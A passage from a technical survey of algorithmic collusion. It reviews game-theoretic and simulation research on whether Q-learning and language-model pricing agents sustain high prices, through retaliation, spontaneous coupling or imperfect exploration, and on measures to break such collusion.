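Players may differ in how far ahead they look. In an example from *Coalition Formation among Farsighted Agents* (2010), three firms earn 12 each in a full cartel and 9 each with no cartel. If only two form a cartel, they earn 8 each and the outsider earns 16. When all three firms are farsighted, the full cartel is the only outcome in the largest consistent set. A firm that left would earn 16 for a while, but the other two would then dissolve their cartel to earn 9 each instead of 8.

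The following example is an inference from the published payoffs. If firm 1 looks only one step ahead, it leaves the cartel to raise its profit from 12 to 16. The other two firms then dissolve their cartel, and everyone gets 9. All three would earn more in a new cartel, but firms 2 and 3 expect firm 1 to leave again and return them to 9, so they have no reason to form one and the collusion ends. Firm 1 earns 3 less than it did in the original cartel, and it would have stayed if it had looked one step further ahead.

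The damage is smaller when the other firms can profitably collude without the short-sighted one. In the five-firm price-leadership example, a short-sighted firm 1 leaves the full cartel to earn more outside, and the other four still earn more together than they would without a cartel. Dissolving their cartel would not help them, because firm 1 would leave any new full cartel too. Firm 1 would also leave a cartel of four, so none of the others can take its place outside.

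Collusion therefore continues at a somewhat lower price. Firm 1's short sight determines who stays out, which foresight alone could not do, and firm 1 also earns the highest profit. In other games, farsighted players can have the advantage. *Matching with Myopic and Farsighted Players* (Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2017) shows that if all the men in a marriage market are myopic and each man's first choice is a farsighted woman, the stable matching that is best for the women is a stable set by itself.

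*Network formation with myopic and farsighted players* (Luo, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2020) gives a general theory of such mixtures. In a chain of moves, farsighted players compare their current payoff with their payoff at the end of the chain, while myopic players compare it with their payoff after the next move. If the paper's definition of a stable set is extended to moves by groups, the full cartel of three firms would still be a stable set by itself, because from every other outcome there is a chain of moves back to it that the players are willing to make. The definition doesn't take into account whether firm 1 will leave the cartel again, so a set that meets it may still describe an arrangement that keeps breaking down.

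The main example is a star, in which one player is linked to all the others and the others have no other links. The star gives the players the highest total payoff, but the player in the centre gets less than the rest. When all the players are farsighted, they all try to avoid the centre, and four players may settle in a less efficient circle instead. With enough farsighted players and at least one myopic one, only stars with a myopic player in the centre are stable. That player gains nothing by cutting a single link, so it stays in the centre.

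If the player in the centre later becomes farsighted, the star breaks up, and a new one forms around another myopic player if there is one. Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch (2023), in *R&D network formation with myopic and farsighted firms*, get a similar result for research alliances. As firms gain foresight, networks with two nearly equal groups soon break up, while those with one large and one small group last forever. A firm that upgrades its pricing agent might similarly end an arrangement that depended on the old agent being myopic.

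### Language models: reasoning ahead and acting on it

A pricing agent has to anticipate its rival's reply without being told to, and then set its price based on that expected reply. Most tests of language models measure something easier, such as whether a model can reason several moves ahead when instructed to.

One common measure is level-k reasoning. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt calls the model a rational game-theory player, tells it to think step by step, and states how sophisticated its opponent is. The model then has to reason one level deeper than its opponent. The wording changes between the fourth and fifth levels, so the new wording,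 rather than the added depth, could cause a drop in performance there.

This measures how many steps ahead a model looks when asked to. In a market, rival sellers don't announce how many steps ahead they look. One condition is closer to a market because the model decides for itself whether to look up its opponent's past choices.

Longer plans do seem to help, at least for models above a certain size. *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (2026) compares planning horizons of 1, 5 and 10 steps for Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025:

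| Model | Win rate, 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 39% | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19% | 28% | 27% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. All four models are small and more than a year old, so their win rates are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. The differences between the four are more useful than the win rates themselves. Only the largest gained from planning beyond five steps, and the smallest gained nothing from planning at all.

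*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) bears most directly on the difference between reasoning and acting. It builds a search tree from the moves and replies that a model writes down while playing a board game. A player using backward induction would start from the positions at the end of the tree, work out what each side would choose there, and carry the values back to the current move. The paper tests whether backward induction predicts the model's moves better than a myopic rule that scores each move only by the position right after it.

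The language models wrote out replies further down the game tree, but those replies didn't guide their choice of move. If pricing agents behave the same way, a written warning about a price war is poor evidence that the threat of one is keeping the price up. The test dates from May 2026, so newer agents may do better, and a board game is very different from a market.

Planning that a model doesn't write down appears to be shorter still. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examines the internal activity of Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same 2025 family, while it reasons through a problem. In a task that requires counting digits to find out whether a total is odd or even, the model's internal state gave hardly any indication of the final answer until late in the reasoning, when the probability of the right answer rose from about 0.5, no better than guessing, to 0.94 and above. The task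 has no opponent, but the result suggests that an agent that sets its price without writing out any reasoning may have little foresight.

Language models appear to look further ahead in repeated games. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (July 2025) collected the reasons that models gave for their moves. About three quarters of these referred to how long the game would last or how likely it was to end. The models adapted their play to this, reasoning that a long future favors cooperation and a short one favors defection. The models tested are at least a generation behind today's.

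The same paper also tried to measure whether players predict what a particular rival will do, which is harder than seeing that the future matters. It had two language models classify each stated reason. Their labels largely matched on whether a player had considered the length of the game, but much less on whether it had modeled its opponent, because the two models used different thresholds for what counts. A remark that a rival "may retaliate" could count or not depending on the classifier, although Chwe's theory requires more foresight than such a remark shows.

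Developers can give a language model some foresight by adding a separate search program. *SAGE* (2026) reviews game-playing agents built this way. The model proposes moves or rates positions, and the program explores what could follow. This makes the agents' strategic choices more reliable, but it takes more computation, and adapting to a particular opponent remains a separate problem. How far ahead a seller looks may therefore depend on how much computation its firm pays for per decision, as well as on the model it uses.

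## Theory of learning agents: which arrangements learning selects

If a rival retaliates against undercutting, a Q-learning agent records a lower value for a low price. The agent may then act as if it had foreseen the retaliation, although it does not reason about its rival's reactions. Theorists have worked out when this happens. They have also found that learners can keep prices high even when there is no retaliation.

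### Spontaneous coupling

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, study Q-learning agents with no memory of past prices. In the two-price dilemma, each agent has one estimate for the high price and one for the low price. The agent usually charges the price with the higher estimate, but in a fixed share of periods, called the exploration rate, it picks a price at random. After each period, it updates only the estimate for the price it charged.

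Two of these agents can keep their prices high most of the time, even though the low price always earns more than the high one. Neither agent remembers what its rival did, so they do this without being able to punish each other.

Suppose both explore in 10 percent of periods, so that each charges the price it currently considers worse in 5 percent. With the payoffs of the dilemma (4 each if both prices are high, 1 each if both are low, and 5 and 0 if one seller undercuts), a cycle develops:

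1. Both agents prefer the high price. It earns 3.8 on average, and they charge it so often that its estimate stays close to 3.8.
2. The occasional low price earns 4.8 on average. Its estimate rises slowly, because each agent charges it in only one period out of 20.
3. One agent's estimate for the low price overtakes the other estimate, and the agent starts to undercut. Its rival now earns almost nothing at the high price, lowers its own estimate for it, and switches too.
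4. When both prefer the low price, it earns only 1.2 on average. They now charge it in 95 percent of periods, so its estimate falls quickly.
5. The high price would earn even less, 0.2, but the agents charge it so rarely that its estimate remains close to 3.8. Both soon prefer it again.

(These estimates are for agents that give no weight to the future. Patient agents go through the same cycle.)

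The agents compare a recent estimate with an outdated one. They mostly learn what each price earns when the rival charges the same price, so the high price looks better, even though the low price earns one unit more whichever price the rival charges. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling because the estimates of two independent agents come to rise and fall together.

They prove the result for agents that start with identical estimates, using an approximation with small and frequent updates. Let c be what a seller gives up by keeping its price high, and b what this adds to its rival's profit. In these terms, coupling requires an exploration rate below

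1 − √(c/b).

In the dilemma, c is 1 and b is 4, so the limit is 50 percent. At 10 percent exploration, the formulas imply that coupled agents prefer the high price about 98 percent of the time and earn about 3.8 each, or 0.93 on the profit index. Some starting estimates lead to lasting mutual defection instead.

If keeping a high price cost a seller 2 instead of 1, the limit would fall to 29 percent. The size of the temptation therefore matters for coupling, whereas Chwe's theory uses only each seller's ranking of the outcomes.

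Coupled agents also recover repeatedly from price wars, whereas farsighted sellers in Chwe's theory never leave mutual defection if they can only move individually. Coupled agents recover because they raise their prices at nearly the same time, which has the same effect as a joint move.

The high prices last only while both agents make the same mistake. An agent of this kind learns to undercut a rival that always keeps its price high. A firm that installed a more accurate agent could therefore end the high prices without any retaliation.

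Coupling disappears if agents learn about both prices equally fast. A seller that knows the demand for its product can work out what the price it didn't charge would have earned in each period and update both estimates. The low price always earns one unit more in this comparison, so the agent learns to charge it regardless of what its rival does.

### A folk theorem for learners

Agents that remember past prices can learn to retaliate. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a learning version of the folk theorem for such agents. The theorem covers Q-learning and a family of methods that includes gradient learning, in which an agent gradually shifts towards strategies that seem to yield higher payoffs.

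A simple rule for the dilemma illustrates the result. Each seller charges the high price if both charged the same price in the last period, and the low price otherwise. An undercut therefore leads to one period of low prices, after which both prices go up again. If the rival follows this rule and the discount factor is 0.95, an accurate Q-table contains these values:

| Last period's prices | Value of the high price now | Value of the low price now |
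|---|---|---|
| The same | 80 | 78.15 |
| Different | 73.15 | 77 |

The values are discounted totals, so 80 is the value of earning 4 in every period. The value of 78.15 already includes the rival's reaction to an undercut, so the agent keeps its price high for the same reason a farsighted seller would.

The rule is a strict equilibrium, meaning that a seller that departs from it in any way is worse off. Small errors in the sellers' estimates therefore don't change the rule. The same price still looks best in each row if no estimate is off by more than about 0.9.

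Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that Q-learners that start close enough to such a table will probably keep following the rule forever. The probability can be as close to 1 as desired if the updates are small enough and shrink with experience. If the players are patient, remember enough periods and see each other's actions, every combination of average payoffs that the classical folk theorem allows has an equilibrium of this kind with payoffs close to it.

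This result is local, so it shows that learners can stay at a collusive equilibrium but not that they will find one. Permanent mutual defection is also a strict equilibrium of the dilemma, so learners that start near it stay there too. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues suggest that the range of starting points that lead to an equilibrium could indicate how likely that equilibrium is, but leave this for future work.

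A collusive arrangement can thus survive small disturbances in learning, but a new agent may start with estimates far outside the safe range.

The result also holds when sellers see only a noisy public signal, if the equilibrium is strict and depends only on recent signals. With private signals, many equilibria require players to keep revising their beliefs about the whole history of play. Agents with finite memory typically cannot represent such strategies.

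### Stochastic stability

Wang and Wu show which equilibrium learning selects, though for agents that do model their rivals. Each agent has a belief about what its rivals do after every recent history and plays approximately the best reply to it. All agents keep their strategies fixed for a long stretch of play, called an epoch. Afterwards, an agent may test its belief against what it has observed. If the belief fails, the agent draws a new one at random. If it passes, the agent still replaces it with probability

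ξ^f(V),

where V is the discounted value the agent expects, f is an increasing function, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes experiments rarer as it gets smaller. The less an agent earns, the more often it experiments.

For example, let f be the agent's average payoff per period. The table compares three arrangements that patient sellers can sustain in the dilemma.

| Average payoffs | Chance that the worse-off seller experiments after a test, ξ = 0.1 | ξ = 0.01 |
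|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 and 4.5 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 and 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

All three arrangements last longer when experiments are rarer, but the lead of the third over the others keeps growing. An arrangement is stochastically stable if the share of time that players spend in it does not vanish as random disturbances become extremely rare. Wang and Wu prove that the stochastically stable arrangements are approximate equilibria, and that among the equilibria available to the learners, they are the ones in which the worst-off player gets the most. (This holds if all agents use the same f.)

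The proof relies on the fact that when one agent experiments with a new belief, its behavior may contradict all the other agents' beliefs. They then draw new beliefs too, and play can move to any equilibrium. How easily play leaves an equilibrium therefore depends only on how often its least satisfied agent experiments.

Wang and Wu apply the theorem to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. They call collusion inevitable in this market, because in every stochastically stable outcome even the least profitable firm earns more than the lowest profit in the one-shot Nash equilibrium. This requires several conditions:

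- Some combination of outputs gives every firm more than the one-shot equilibrium does.
- Firms are patient and see a sufficiently accurate public signal of everyone's output.
- Firms remember enough periods for a punishment of that length to outweigh the gain from one deviation. By the same condition, one period is enough in the dilemma, where a period of low prices costs 3 and undercutting gains 1. If undercutting paid 10 instead of 5, they would have to remember three.
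- The firms share the same f, and someone has chosen suitable values for the other learning parameters.

If the firms are also identical, their joint profit can come close to the maximum they could earn by producing equal amounts. Longer memory never lowers the worst-off player's expected payoff in the selected equilibrium, because agents with a long memory can still follow any rule that needs only a short one.

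The procedure differs greatly from ordinary pricing software. The firms must know enough about demand and costs to calculate best replies, start and end their epochs together, and restart the game many times to gather data. Their beliefs must also align by chance. In the dilemma with one period of memory, a seller whose beliefs are probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points has 161,051 possible beliefs. The agents may therefore take a very long time to reach or return to a collusive arrangement, even if it then lasts.

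### Random experiments and planned deviations

In Chwe's theory, a coalition leaves an outcome because it expects to reach a better one, whereas Wang and Wu's agents leave because of a random experiment, and nobody chooses what comes next. An arrangement that withstands one kind of departure may therefore not withstand the other.

Mutual defection in the dilemma withstands planned deviations if sellers can only move individually, but random experiments soon end it because both sellers earn little and often experiment.

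Learning can also select between equal and unequal arrangements when foresight alone does not. When farsighted sellers can move together, whether they settle on payoffs of 4 and 4 or 2 and 4.5 depends only on their expectations. Under Wang and Wu's learning process, the equal division lasts longer because a seller experiments more often when its payoff is only 2.

A firm that plans ahead could exploit this by making its agent harder to satisfy, even though the agent itself still doesn't plan any deviation. Suppose the second seller's agent experiments as often as if it earned only half its actual payoff. The selected division then moves from 4 and 4 to about 2.2 for the first seller and 4.4 for the second. Wang and Wu describe the general effect, and these numbers come from applying their rule to the dilemma.

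Stochastically stable arrangements are approximate equilibria, so a single seller cannot gain much from a planned deviation. Wang and Wu do not consider joint deviations, such as an agreement to end a price war early.

### Learners that cannot collude

Nisan and Zerah prove the opposite result for "domination-avoiding" agents, which almost never charge a price if another price would have earned more in nearly every period so far. In the dilemma, the low price would have earned more in every period, so these agents stop charging the high one.

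When agents can choose among many prices, they stop charging high ones in stages. In one of Nisan and Zerah's markets, production is free, every customer buys from one of two sellers, and the competitive price is 2. Suppose prices can go up to 10. Whatever the rival charges, a price of about 8.0 earns more than any higher price, so both agents eventually stop charging more than that. Once they have, prices above 6.4 are never worthwhile, then those above 5.0, then 3.9, and so on towards 2. A similar process eliminates prices that are too low.

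Nisan and Zerah prove that two domination-avoiding agents with identical costs and equally attractive products almost always end up within two price steps of the competitive price. Domination-avoiding agents include many standard learning algorithms and agents that reply to their rival's average past behavior.

However, it does not include every algorithm with low regret. An agent's external regret is what the best fixed price would have earned minus what the agent earned. Suppose both sellers in the same market charge 10 in ten periods out of eleven and 100 in the eleventh. Each earns about 9.1 per period, compared with 1 at the competitive price. The best fixed price is about 95, which would earn 8.6, so neither seller has positive regret.

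Domination-avoiding agents would not keep this up. A price of 95 earns more than 100 against either of the rival's prices, so they would stop charging 100. After that, they would have no reason to charge 10 either.

Memory alone does not make collusion possible. If an agent runs a separate domination-avoiding algorithm for each recent history, the combination is still domination-avoiding. The theorem does not apply to Q-learners with memory because they value future profits. In the Q-table above, undercutting earns 5 instead of 4 in the current period, but the agent keeps its price high because undercutting lowers the total once future profits are included.

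Coupled agents escape it for another reason. They may give no weight to the future, but they rely on outdated estimates and so don't detect that the low price would have earned more. An agent that sees only its own profit can still avoid this mistake. The standard algorithm EXP3 gets no other information, and Nisan and Zerah show that it is domination-avoiding.

The theorems are therefore compatible, because each applies to different agents or different starting points:

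| Result | Memory of past play | Weight on future payoffs | Starting point | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banchio and Mantegazza, coupling | None | Any | Identical estimates, within a certain range | Mostly high prices |
| Askenazi-Golan and colleagues | Long enough for the equilibrium | High | Near a strict equilibrium | That equilibrium, collusive or not |
| Wang and Wu, collusion result | Long enough for punishment | High | Any | Collusion |
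| Nisan and Zerah | Any finite number of histories | None | Any | Close to the competitive price |

Learners can therefore reach the same outcomes as farsighted sellers, but only the second and third results involve deterrence like that in Chwe's theory. In both, the agents must value the future and remember enough to punish.

### When one seller stops using an agent

A firm may also return pricing to a person. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies a market with N sellers in which the lowest price wins all the customers. Prices range from 0 to 1, and production is free. The AI agents start in an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game, where the price may be 1, the maximum. One seller then switches to a no-regret strategy, whose average external regret shrinks to zero over time. This strategy represents a person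 who sets prices by simple rules.

The price after the switch depends largely on how the other agents threaten to respond to any price below 1. If they charge 0, the price collapses. If they charge 1/N, which is still enough to deter undercutting, the price stays close to 1/N.

There is a limit to how high the price can stay. The sellers share a total profit of at most 1, so the least profitable one earns at most 1/N. It must not be able to earn noticeably more by switching, or the original arrangement would not have been an equilibrium. After the switch, therefore, no fixed price p can earn it much more than 1/N. This means that the lowest of the other sellers' prices can be above p in at most about 1/(Np) of the periods. Adding this up over all values of p gives a maximum average price of

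1/N + ∫ 1/(Np) dp = (1 + ln N)/N,

where the integral runs from 1/N to 1. This equals 0.85 for two sellers, 0.52 for five and 0.06 for a hundred. Collina and colleagues construct equilibria that reach this level in the limit of many periods and very fine price steps. They prove that the price has the same order of magnitude whenever the seller that switches earned no more than the median profit.

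The result does not extend to the most profitable seller. In one equilibrium, that seller charges slightly less than 1 and wins every customer, while threats keep the others' prices at 1. If that seller switches to a no-regret strategy, the price stays close to 1.

If M sellers switch, the average price is at most about M/e^(M−1), regardless of which sellers switch and what the others do. This bound is 0.74 for two sellers, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five. The weak bound for two sellers is consistent with Nisan and Zerah's finding that two low-regret sellers can still collude.

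These results assume that the remaining agents keep their old strategies. If they know that a seller has switched and how it now behaves, they can form a new equilibrium with a price close to 1, however many sellers there are. Collina and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists, but not that agents would find it. Still, collusion may survive a change of seller more easily if the other agents treat the change as the start of a new game, as in Chwe's theory, than if they carry out threats meant for the old one.

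### Penalizing retaliation

In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) try to break collusion by changing agents' rewards. They compare how an agent behaves after its rival cooperates with how it behaves after its rival defects, and subtract a penalty from the agent's reward in proportion to the difference. An agent that ignores its rival's last move receives no penalty, while one that always switches from a high to a low price after a defection receives the full penalty.

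If the penalty is large enough, two Q-learners provably cannot settle on an equilibrium in which punishment sustains high prices. The theorem assumes that learning converges and that the designer can distinguish cooperation from defection fairly reliably. The required penalty is very large. In the dilemma, where payoffs run from 0 to 5, the full penalty would have to exceed 5 in every period.

Removing retaliation does not guarantee competitive prices. Sivachandran and Paleja point out that both agents may settle on always charging the monopoly price. Spontaneous coupling could produce a similar result. Agents without memory do not base their prices on the rival's last move, so they would incur no penalty even if their prices stayed high.

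For this reason, Sivachandran and Paleja also give the agents invented experiences in which they undercut and the rival does not respond. They have no proof that this works, but in their two-seller simulations, the penalty alone only partly reduced collusion, while adding the invented experiences nearly eliminated it. The invented experiences might also help against coupling, because coupled agents underestimate the value of undercutting after every price war, and the invented experiences raise that estimate.

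## Simulations with Q-learning agents

When two Q-learners keep their prices high, they may have learned to retaliate against undercutting, or each may still overestimate what a high price earns. Researchers have argued about which explanation is right for simulated markets since Calvano and colleagues published their results in 2020.

### A forced price cut

In each of 1,000 sessions, two agents set prices until their strategies stopped changing. With the learning speed and exploration schedule that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the average profit index was 0.85. Other settings gave averages between 0.7 and 0.9.

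Calvano and colleagues then forced one agent for a single period to charge the most profitable price against its rival's current price. From the next period on, both agents followed the strategies they had learned. The rival cut its price too. Both prices stayed low for a while but were usually back at their original levels within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases, and on average it lowered the agent's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent.

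When both agents had been charging 1.78 and one cut its price, the rival responded with a price of about 1.54 whether the cut was large or small. After a small cut, the agent that had undercut also lowered its price further, even though its rival had not yet reacted. If prices had just been drifting back to their usual level, it would have raised its price instead. Calvano and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent has learned to anticipate the punishment.

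They also traced what the finished strategies would do after each of the 225 possible price combinations. In 92 percent of sessions, every combination led back to the usual prices, even if both sellers started with low prices. Like coupled agents, these Q-learners can escape mutual defection because they raise their prices at the same time, in their case because both have learned to do so after seeing the same low prices.

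No pair of agents learned to punish forever. Calvano and colleagues explain that random experiments would eventually have set off such a price war, trapping the agents until further experiments happened to get both of them out.

Collusion weakened when the market became more complicated, but it didn't disappear:

| Market | Average profit index |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
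| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| Two sellers, one with a quarter of the other's unit cost | 0.71 |
| Two sellers, demand varies strongly at random | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |

When costs differ, the sellers also have to divide the gains from collusion, which Chwe's theory leaves to their expectations. By trial and error, the Q-learners arrived at a division that favored the seller with the higher costs.

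The last row is the most relevant to durability. The outsider stayed for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. Punishments were mild, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases. But the agents had learned in a market where the outsider came and went from the start, so the result doesn't show how an established pair would respond to its first newcomer.

### The dispute over punishment

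Calvano and colleagues also tested agents that could not collude in their sense of the word. Agents without memory scored only slightly above 0.12, the score that rounding up the competitive price would give. Agents with memory but a discount factor of 0.35 scored 0.16. This suggested that the high prices depended on agents being able to punish and giving future profits enough weight for punishment to deter them.

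Asker, Fershtman and Pakes then found high prices among Q-learners that had no memory. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, attributed this to how those agents explored. The agents started with very high estimates of what every price would earn, and switched prices only when experience had lowered the estimate for the current one. When Calvano and colleagues used random exploration instead, agents without memory ended up at the lowest available price above cost or one step higher. The agents with inflated starting estimates kept their prices high even with a discount factor close to zero, at which no future punishment could matter to them.

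Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, disputes that exploration of this kind is the exception. Lambin replicated the original simulations and reports that their memoryless version also produces prices above the competitive level. In this account, agents form their first estimates while their rivals are still experimenting. All the agents then explore less at the same time, and they rarely try the prices whose estimates have become wrong. They may therefore never discover that undercutting would be profitable. The same learning process produces the price wars that follow a forced price cut, but those wars don't keep prices high. The explanation resembles spontaneous coupling but covers more general forms of demand than the prisoner's dilemma.

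Other results make the price wars look less like deliberate deterrence. In *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that agents start price wars after a rival raises its price as well as after it cuts it. Some pairs settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and punished departures from them. Epivent and Lambin acknowledge that equilibrium strategies can include such reactions, but a seller protecting a high price has no obvious reason to punish a rival for charging more.

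*Artificial Intelligence* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) studies agents that operate batteries and again identifies imperfect exploration as a possible source of seemingly collusive behavior. *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) likewise attributes high profits to insufficient exploration and suggests that more sophisticated algorithms might compete harder.

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) uses a market simple enough to read the agents' strategies directly. The most successful agents learned "win-stay, lose-shift". In the two-price dilemma, an agent following this rule responds to an undercut with one period of low prices, which is enough to deter a patient rival.

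In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, settings with harsher punishment also tended to have higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76. This is what we would expect if punishment supports the high prices, but it isn't conclusive, because the settings also differ in how fast agents learn and how much they explore, and these could affect both punishment and profits.

### Keeping or changing partners

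In September 2026, Arslan and colleagues tested whether prices depend on agents meeting the same rival repeatedly. They made retaliation impossible and checked whether prices stayed high. They registered their hypotheses and main analysis before the first run, so readers can distinguish their planned tests from patterns they noticed afterwards.

Each run had four agents, which traded in pairs for 8,000 rounds. The market was the one from Calvano and colleagues' simulations, but with 33 possible prices. In half of the runs, every agent kept the same partner throughout. In the other half, the agents changed partners at random about every 50 rounds. Arslan and colleagues also varied whether agents could see their rival's prices and whether they could send short messages. They ran each of the eight combinations five times, which gave 40 runs, or 20 pairs of runs that differed in whether partners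 stayed together. Each agent used a Q-table to choose prices and had a small language model attached, but the language model could not change which price ranked highest.

The table gives the difference that keeping the same partner made.

| Outcome | Difference | 95 percent interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit index, averaged over training | +0.27 | 0.20 to 0.35 | Registered, primary test |
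| Punishment beyond a static best response | +1.48 | −1.50 to 4.75 | Registered, inconclusive |
| Final profit index, rival's prices hidden | +0.52 | 0.42 to 0.62 | Found afterwards |
| Final profit index, rival's prices visible | +0.15 | −0.13 to 0.46 | Found afterwards |

The primary result is strong for this market. The difference was positive in all 20 pairs of runs, and an ordinary Q-learner without a language model reproduced it in all 25 further sets of runs. (That replication was exploratory.)

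The punishment test forced a seller to cut its price by four steps. A rival that then lowers its own price may be punishing the cut, or may simply find a lower price more profitable. To separate the two, Arslan and colleagues calculated how a seller that responds only to current prices would have reacted, and subtracted this from the actual reaction. They measured the difference in price steps, added up over 25 rounds. The test had only about an even chance of detecting the smallest effect they cared about, so its result is weak evidence either way.

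Subtracting the static best response greatly affects how one reads a price war. On the 43 percent of starts where the agents' tables were too coarse for the rival to detect the price cut, the rival never responded. On the other starts, the static best response accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment in three of the four conditions with visible prices, and exceeded it in the fourth. Arslan and colleagues had registered this correction, but they only later separated out the starts where the rival could not detect the cut.

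A similar correction applies to the 2020 simulations. In that market, the static best response to a price of 1.78 is about 1.61, and the best response to 1.61 is about 1.53. A seller that only replied to current prices would therefore lower its price by 0.08 after the most profitable undercut, while the rival in Calvano and colleagues' example lowered its price by 0.24. About a third of the first response is then not punishment, and the rest still needs an explanation. (This calculation comes from the market's demand formula and is not a published result.)

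### High prices that nobody defends

When the rival's prices were hidden, an agent could not respond to an undercut. The profit index still averaged 0.53 for agents that kept their partners, compared with 0.23 for those that didn't. Most of these high prices were not in equilibrium. At 80 percent of the starting points for lasting partners, a four-step price cut would have raised profit immediately without a response from the rival. This analysis was not part of the registered plan.

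Q-learners that can't see their rivals' prices can't retaliate against a price cut, but they may still punish themselves. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, shows that Q-learners which ignore their rivals' actions can learn to do this after a deviation, and that it can stabilize high prices. Arslan and colleagues found many profitable price cuts, which suggests that self-punishment did not sustain most of the high prices in their simulations. Hansen, Misra and Pai, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, found that algorithms which ignore competitors' prices can also reach the monopoly outcome if their price experiments are informative enough, and the competitive outcome if the experiments are too noisy.

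In exploratory runs of a million rounds, Arslan and colleagues checked whether the high prices would eventually disappear. These are the average final profit indices for the agents' Q-tables without messages:

| | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's prices hidden | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Rival's prices visible | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The effect of keeping a partner lasted when prices were hidden. When prices were visible, agents that changed partners almost caught up with those that kept the same partner, and nine of the ten runs ended with a full pattern of punishment and recovery. Both sides of the dispute may therefore be partly right. High prices can emerge and last without retaliation, and agents that can see each other's prices may learn to retaliate if they train long enough.

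Spontaneous coupling could explain the hidden-price result, since two agents that keep meeting learn from the same series of prices. Several exploratory tests are consistent with this. The effect vanished when there were only two agents, so that "changing" partners always meant meeting the same one again. Prices were roughly the same whether each agent had three permanent partners or partners were constantly reshuffled. But an agent with several partners may also just be responding to their average behavior, which is more competitive, and these tests don't distinguish between the two explanations.

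Arslan and colleagues also ran a registered test relevant to what happens when a firm replaces its agent. They took trained agents that had always had the same partner and paired them with another agent from the same run. The profit index fell by 0.18 on average. A later breakdown showed that it fell by 0.33 when prices were visible but by only 0.02 when they were hidden. Profits were therefore higher to begin with when prices were visible, but more vulnerable to a change of partner, at least before the agents had time to learn again. In a follow-up with complete strangers, agents used to changing partners also lost profit, so the drop may result from meeting any stranger.

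Arslan and colleagues also tested whether agents could keep a collusive equilibrium that had been set up for them. The agents with Q-tables kept it at 28 of 30 test points while still exploring. The small language model trained without a table lost it within 250 rounds and never found such an equilibrium by itself. A simplified version of the same training method also never found collusion but did preserve it when its choices were nearly deterministic, so an agent's ability to reach collusion is a poor guide to its ability to keep it.

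### The extension to language models

In separate, exploratory experiments, untrained language models chose the prices. Each played 500 rounds and saw its own last 30 rounds. The agents either kept their partners or changed them every round. The table shows the profit index over the last 100 rounds when the prompt left out the rival's price.

| Model | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
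| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, repeated with new random seeds | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The partner effect appeared only in the Qwen models. In the 7B model, it fell by about half, to 0.23, when the prompt showed only rounds with the current partner, so about half of the effect came from the mixed history that an agent with many partners sees. When the prompt included the rival's price, the effect in the 7B model was 0.22 in the first ten sets of runs and 0.01 in the next ten.

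Unlike the Q-table experiment, these experiments don't rule out retaliation. Demand had no random component, so a model could in principle have worked out its rival's price from its own sales. The models are also small and date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the agents firms could use today.

### Durability as a share of time

In all these Q-learning experiments, exploration stops or nearly stops, so little disturbs a strategy once the agents have learned it. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) argues that firms would probably keep their agents exploring, since demand and competitors change. It studies the repeated dilemma with agents that remember one period and never stop exploring or learning.

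Meylahn and Schäfer prove that if each update is small enough, such agents keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each strategy is the best reply to some strategy. So when cooperation and defection are both equilibria, neither can last forever. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measure the share of time agents spend in cooperative strategies. They conjecture that this share approaches a fixed value regardless of the agents' starting estimates, and their simulations are consistent with this if agents explore and learn fast enough.

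To predict the share, they compare win-stay, lose-shift with permanent defection. An agent abandons a strategy when random fluctuations reverse the order of its two estimates in some situation, which happens more easily if the estimates are close together. Meylahn and Schäfer find the smallest gap under each strategy and predict that the strategy with the larger one will dominate. Cooperation should dominate if the discount factor exceeds

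δᶜ = 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]).

Here T is the payoff from undercutting, R from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection and S from being undercut, and ε is the exploration rate. For the payoffs 5, 4, 1 and 0, the formulas give:

| Exploration rate | Smallest gap, win-stay, lose-shift (δ = 0.95) | Smallest gap, permanent defection | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
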